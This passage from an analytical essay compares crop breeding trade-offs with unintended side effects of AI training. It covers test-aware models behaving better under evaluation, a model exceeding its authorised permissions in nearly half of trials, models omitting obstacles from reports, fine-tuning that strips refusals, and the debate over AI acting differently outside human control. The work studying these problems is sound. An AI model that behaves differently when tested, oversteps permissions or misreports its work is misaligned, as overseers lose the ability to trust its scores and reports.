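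Some users disliked the new models for reasons that the main benchmarks don't capture. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability, with 62 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet 极客公园 reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found Astra unstable and strange, and that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Shumer posted this eight minutes after the launch, and a few prominent critics are not a representative sample of users.

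OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with them. In a launch message quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". OpenAI evidently knew of this weakness when it released the models. In April 2025 the company had also heard doubts about how a model felt to use, but it told users about them only after withdrawing the model.

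### Tests that a model recognises

Properties that developers track can improve quickly. For example, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

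The result fits the experience of breeders who began selecting for zinc or fertility, since a property improved after someone started to measure it. The comparison does not show what caused the improvement. The developers may have trained directly against the behaviour, or it may have become rarer as the models got better at understanding what people wanted. Companies are also more likely to announce large improvements than small ones.

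GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Mowshowitz's list of system card highlights. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score makes its ordinary behaviour look better than it is.

The rate that a test records is an average of two rates:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

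Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test scenarios it recognises as tests and in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, its measured misbehaviour rate is 8.4%. If a later version recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. In real use, where little would suggest a test, both versions would misbehave about 10% of the time.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can make an AI test less accurate for a newer model than for an older one, even when the developer runs it in the same way. Chemists measuring zinc don't have this problem, because grain contains the same amount of zinc whether or not anyone analyses it.

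The published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't show how much of the fall, if any, came from the newer model recognising the test. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated. Estimating that share would require knowing how each model behaved in the scenarios it thought were real. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and a model that writes about its suspicions may not change its behaviour because of them.

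Mowshowitz concludes from GPT-6.2's results that a new model with the same test scores as the old one is probably worse in practice if tests become more misleading with each model and models also take on harder work. The argument is sound if models do behave better when they recognise a test, but that effect could be anywhere from negligible to large, and its size can't be determined from equal scores alone.

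OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, disclosed that it had risen, and released the model. Accepting more evaluation awareness differs from accepting a known amount of yellow rust in a crop, because it makes the model's other test results less certain. A developer who accepts a higher rate of unreported obstacles still knows roughly how the model will behave for users.

One partial remedy is to make tests resemble real work. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the requests that OpenAI's staff send to Codex. These tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use than an invented scenario with an obvious temptation. But engineers at an AI company mostly ask for help with software, so the simulation would be a poor guide to how a model treats someone who wants advice about a divorce.

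## Which mechanisms carry over from breeding to AI training

Breeders who selected for yield often lowered protein or zinc, and researchers who trained models on mathematics made some of them less likely to answer "I don't know". These outcomes look alike but could have different causes. Evidence from crops applies to AI only where the same mechanism operates in both, or where the same mathematics describes different mechanisms.

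### A model of a shared budget

One possible common mechanism is competition for a limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such competition makes an incomplete objective harmful. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and uses an AI system to improve them. The system's objective can include only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. One limit applies to all of them:

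C(s) ≤ 0

Here s is the list of attribute values, and C rises whenever any of them rises. Once C reaches the limit, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

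Their example is a website that ranks posts for users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A cap of 100 on the sum of the squares of these four values represents users' limited attention. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. The starting values below are illustrative.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
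|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 10 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first, because revenue started low and was easy to raise, then falls below its starting level while the system's score keeps climbing. A designer who checked the site only partway through would conclude that the objective worked well.

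A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Losses are limited in the website example because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Negative values would also use up budget, since their squares are positive.

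### What the model recommends

One remedy is to hold constant the attributes that the system's score omits. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the remaining attributes as the person does. Breeders can do this for a single trait with a restricted selection index, but only if they measure the trait. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it would be hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

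The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each check, the person includes the J attributes that currently offer the most value per unit of budget. Diversity is the lowest of the four at the partway stage, so raising it uses the least budget and it should now enter the objective. American dairy breeders made a similar change when they added fertility to their index in 2003.

This second method guarantees improvement only if the system changes little between checks and lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for one in the objective. A system that fails the second condition might give up a great deal of diversity for almost no revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Indian rice breeding may have been wasteful in this way, since newer cultivars had a third less zinc and no significant gain in yield, though breeders may have gained something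 the trial did not measure, such as disease resistance.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person includes only the attributes that offer the most and the least value per unit of budget and holds the rest constant. On the website, this would bring all four values to 5, for a total of 20.

In this model, the person can see every attribute, and the only limit is how many the objective can include. The model fits dairy fertility before 2003 but not zinc in the Nebraska wheat programme, where breeders could not have known when to add zinc to their criteria.

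### Budgets in grain and in neural networks

Grain meets the model's central assumption because the parts of a kilogram must add up to a kilogram, so a larger share of starch means a smaller share of something else. Protein fits the model well because it makes up a substantial share of the grain.

Zinc fits less well. Removing all 35 grams of zinc from a tonne of wheat would make room for only 35 grams of starch, which no yield trial could detect. The theorem still holds, because a perfect optimiser would exploit even that gain, but real breeders would have no incentive to remove zinc.

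Neural networks may have several fixed resources that force trade-offs, the clearest of which is probability. The probabilities of all the replies a model might give to a question add up to 1, so training that makes a guess more likely must make the other replies, including "I don't know", less likely as a group. This trade-off applies only to replies that exclude one another. An answer can be both correct and polite, so training can make answers more correct without making them less polite.

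Training examples are another limited resource. When Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of their mathematics problems with unanswerable ones, the models had fewer problems to learn mathematics from, and most lost some accuracy.

The third candidate is the network's capacity, which is limited because the network has a fixed number of weights, the numbers that training changes. Forgetting tends to be milder in larger models, which is consistent with scarce capacity. Other evidence counts against this explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could remove most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples restored the refusals. A hundred examples are unlikely to have filled the network, and the quick recovery suggests that the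 ability to refuse was still there.

Some pairs of model properties therefore compete for a shared budget, but no known budget covers all properties, so the theorem does not imply that every untracked property will decline.

### The effect of one training step

A more general comparison needs no shared resource. Let θ be the list of a model's weights, J the score that training raises and q a property that nobody tracks. The gradient ∇J lists how much J would change for a small increase in each weight, and ∇q does the same for q. One training step changes the weights by:

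Δθ = ηP∇J

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. P is a matrix that rescales the step, so that some weights move further than their slopes alone would dictate. For a small step, the change in q is approximately its slope for each weight multiplied by how far that weight moved, added up over all the weights:

Δq ≈ η(∇q)ᵀP∇J

The property improves if the two gradients, after rescaling, point in broadly the same direction. It declines if they point in opposite directions and barely changes if they are at right angles. *GradShield* (2026) proves a version of this formula for a model's safety score and uses it to find harmful examples in fine-tuning data.

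Lande's equation for breeding, Δz = Gβ, has the same form. G rescales the selection gradient β just as P rescales ∇J. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent", and *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) also treats it as a learning rule. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection and the main methods of training neural networks into a single law:

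Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this law, f is the slope of performance and M rescales that slope. The term b covers influences such as momentum, which carries earlier steps forward, and ξ is random noise.

The match becomes more exact if genes take the place of weights. When genes are inherited independently, the genetic covariance between yield and zinc is a sum over genes:

covariance = sum of (effect on yield × effect on zinc × variance of the gene)

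If P rescales each weight separately, the formula for Δq is a sum over weights in the same way:

Δq ≈ η × sum of (slope of J × slope of q × scaling of the weight)

A gene that is identical in every plant has no variance, so it contributes nothing to the response to selection. Similarly, a weight that the developer freezes during training contributes nothing to the change in the model. A pleiotropic gene, which affects more than one trait, corresponds to a weight that affects both the score and the untracked property.

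Suppose a model has two weights, ∇J is (3, 1) and η is 0.01. Plain gradient ascent moves the weights by 0.03 and 0.01. Adam, a widely used training method, moves every weight by the same amount on its first step, so both move by 0.01.

| Gradient of q | Change in q, plain step | Change in q, Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.02 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | −0.02 |

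The score J rises in every case, by 0.10 with the plain step and 0.04 with Adam's. The untracked property may rise, fall or stay the same, as grain zinc may when breeders select for yield. The training method can also change the result even when the objective and model are identical. In the second row, q falls under one method and stays the same under the other. Two wheat populations can likewise respond differently to the same selection if different genes vary in them.

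### How well the formula predicts

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the formula on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using insecure code as the training data. Training on such code can lead models to misbehave in unrelated conversations. For 75 groups of unrelated questions, Nadaf calculated how much Adam's first step should raise the probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one, then trained the model and measured the actual changes. The forecasts correlated with these changes at 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was still much the same after 375 steps.

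The formula succeeded mostly by identifying questions on which the model's answers shift easily under any training. Its forecasts for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material correlated at 0.99 across the groups of questions. The first training step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards harmful answers than the first step on insecure code did. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The formula predicted which answers would shift, but was much less useful for telling which dataset would do more harm.

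*Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested whether gradients can separate insecure code from closely matched secure code. When one example of each was compared, the insecure one had a gradient more similar to that of harmful answers about 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% in a Mistral model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Breeders estimate genetic correlations from many related plants over at least one generation. A developer can calculate the training equivalent before the first training step, but only with a test for q. Without that test, the developer can't calculate ∇q, just as breeders without zinc data can't estimate the covariance between yield and zinc.

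### Properties that earlier training had improved

The formula predicts no change in a property that is already at its best, because the slope is zero there, as at the top of a hill. Yet a step in any direction makes the property worse. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this case for safety behaviour that developers had trained into a model. Near the peak, the decline grows with the square of the distance moved along sensitive directions, which are the combinations of weights that most affect the behaviour.

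Genetic drift is a poor model for side effects in a large network, because a random step would be nearly harmless. If a model has a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random step puts on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length along those directions. But training steps are not random. In Nadaf's experiment, the step for ordinary chat overlapped with the gradient for harmful answers thousands of times more than a random direction did.

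Springer and colleagues also showed that training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, the loss then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early on. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

They call this decline inevitable, but their proof applies only when training on the new task curves towards the sensitive directions. Measuring that curving takes too much computation, so their experiments tested only part of the theory. They scored how far fine-tuning had moved a model along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones. It did not reliably separate them when they used a method that needs less computation because it trains only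 a small set of added weights.

Guo and colleagues' results fit the hilltop picture. Refusals collapsed to a similar degree whether the researchers chose harmless examples whose gradients conflicted with safety, harmless examples with little conflict, or harmless examples at random. The loss of refusals therefore did not require conflicting gradients.

The effect of later training on a neglected property should therefore depend on that property's history, as the effect of breeding does for zinc and flavour in crops. A property that no stage of training ever improved could get better or worse, while one that developers trained earlier and then left out of later training is more likely to get worse.

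### Where breeding and training differ

Dilution in the strict sense rarely applies to AI, because it requires a ratio whose denominator grows, such as zinc per gram of grain when grain yield rises. Most model properties, such as the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, have no such denominator. The exceptions are rates per word or per page. If a model's answers become three times longer but still contain two useful warnings, the warnings per word fall by two thirds, and a reader who skims may miss them.

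Breeding also selects among variants that already exist, while gradient training calculates a change to every weight, but this difference is smaller than it sounds. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by random mutation and selection is equivalent, for small mutations, to following the gradient with added noise. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient training as a form of selection. It answers the objection that gradient training's changes are not random by noting that breeders control variation too.

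Breeding and training do differ in their supply of variation. In breeding, G describes the plants a programme has, and selection or chance can eliminate their useful variants. Frank explains that when training adjusts a single model, the scaling does not have to come from variation in a population. A developer can choose it, and a weight that moved one way can move back later.

Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because it rewards answers the model already produces. A correct method that the model uses once in a thousand attempts may never come up in training, so it earns no reward and can become even rarer. Wheat breeders can similarly lose a rare variant if none of the parents they choose carries it.

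Linkage between neighbouring genes has a loose counterpart in product releases, but no close one inside a neural network. When a company releases several changes together, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, a harmful change can spread with useful ones until someone tests them separately.

Other differences affect how quickly people can notice and repair a loss.

| | Crop breeding | AI training |
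|---|---|---|
| Time to a new release | 6 to 13 years for wheat | Months |
| Keeping the old version | Someone must store and regrow seed | Developers can copy the weights exactly |
| Reaction to being tested | None | A model may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Limiting unwanted change | Repeated crosses back to the old parent | A penalty for moving away from the earlier model |

A company can withdraw a bad AI model in days, but a company that moves fast also makes more changes before anyone has studied the last one. This matters for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee, which fails if the system changes too much between checks. Breeders move slowly enough to analyse each generation's grain, though few have done so for minerals.

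The penalty for moving away from the earlier model also protects less than it seems to. Developers usually compute it from the model's answers to the training questions, but Springer and colleagues show that the loss of a trained behaviour depends on how far the model's answers have moved on the questions that call for that behaviour. A penalty computed on mathematics problems does not directly limit changes in the model's medical advice. Crossing back to an old parent similarly gives incomplete protection, because even 1% of foreign DNA can include a gene with a large effect.

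### Breeding as an analogy in the AI debate

Some writers compare AI training to breeding, mostly to argue about whether developers can give AI systems the values they intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have compared training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. They infer that training an AI to pursue one goal may produce a system that pursues a different one.

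Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that "animal breeding would be a better analogy", because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought people bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour, but that breeding could plausibly fail at abilities far beyond that range.

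The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* uses dogs as its example. Breeders chose dogs' living conditions and which behaviour to reward, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient training should do better because it adjusts every weight, while breeders have to wait for a useful variant to appear. A language model can also represent a complicated idea such as human welfare, which a dog's genome cannot.

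Opponents answer that selection controls only the traits someone checks. Bulldogs and pugs have the looks their breeders wanted but have trouble breathing. Dog breeding also starts from a familiar animal with a limited range of possible behaviour, while a neural network could turn out strange in ways nobody thought to test. They add that an AI system might behave well as an assistant but differently once it had the power to act without human control, and no realistic test can give it that much power in advance.

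Defenders of the analogy can reply in part that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, far more guidance than a dog breeder can give, and that networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples. It is still disputed whether the simplest rule is the one developers intend.

The examples of friendly dogs and breathless pugs don't conflict. Breeders improved the traits they selected for, and pugs' breathing got worse because it depends on the shape of the face. Christiano's argument concerns a trait that people select for directly, so it offers little reassurance about a property that developers don't select for. The pug is the closer parallel for such a property, but it shows only that a neglected trait can get worse when it is linked to a selected one, and neither example shows how often that happens.

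The essay warns against relying on any of these comparisons and recommends studying AI models directly. It notes that narrow training can broadly change a model's personality, which rarely happens in people.

### Matching the research methods

Methods from crop research have close counterparts in AI, and the AI versions avoid some of the old problems while adding new ones.

| Crop research | Closest AI counterpart | Main weakness of the AI version |
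|---|---|---|
| Food tables from different decades | Published scores from different releases | Companies change or drop tests |
| Archived grain analysed with one method | Saved answers from old models, graded with one method | The old questions may not reveal the property |
| Old and new cultivars grown side by side | Old and new models given the same test | The newer model may recognise the test more often |
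| Wheat lines that differ in one piece of DNA | Copies of a model that differ in one part of their training | Results from small models may not hold for large ones |
| A dairy herd kept without selection | A copy trained for as long on unrelated examples | Those examples can have side effects too |

Stored model weights are more like stored seed than like Rothamsted's archived grain. The grain preserves what an old cultivar produced in one field and one season, so researchers cannot use it to find out how the cultivar would have grown with more nitrogen. Weights preserve the model itself, so a developer who invents a test in 2027 can run it on a 2024 model and a new one under identical conditions, which is impossible with harvests from different years.

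The results of such a test still depend on the conditions. In the breeders' equation P = E + G + G×E, the environment (E) corresponds to the prompt, software and tools around the model. GPT-6.2 omitted fewer obstacles when OpenAI's coding agent supplied extra instructions, so the same weights can look reliable in one product and less so in another. Researchers comparing two models should therefore use several sets of instructions, as wheat breeders use several sites, and repeat each question because a model's answers vary between attempts.

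Asking a model repeated questions costs far less than planting extra field plots, so a study of old and new models could measure hundreds of properties, compared with 63 in the German wheat trial. Access to old models is a harder problem than cost. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but only the company holds the weights of a closed one, so if it withdraws the model, outside researchers have only saved answers and published scores.
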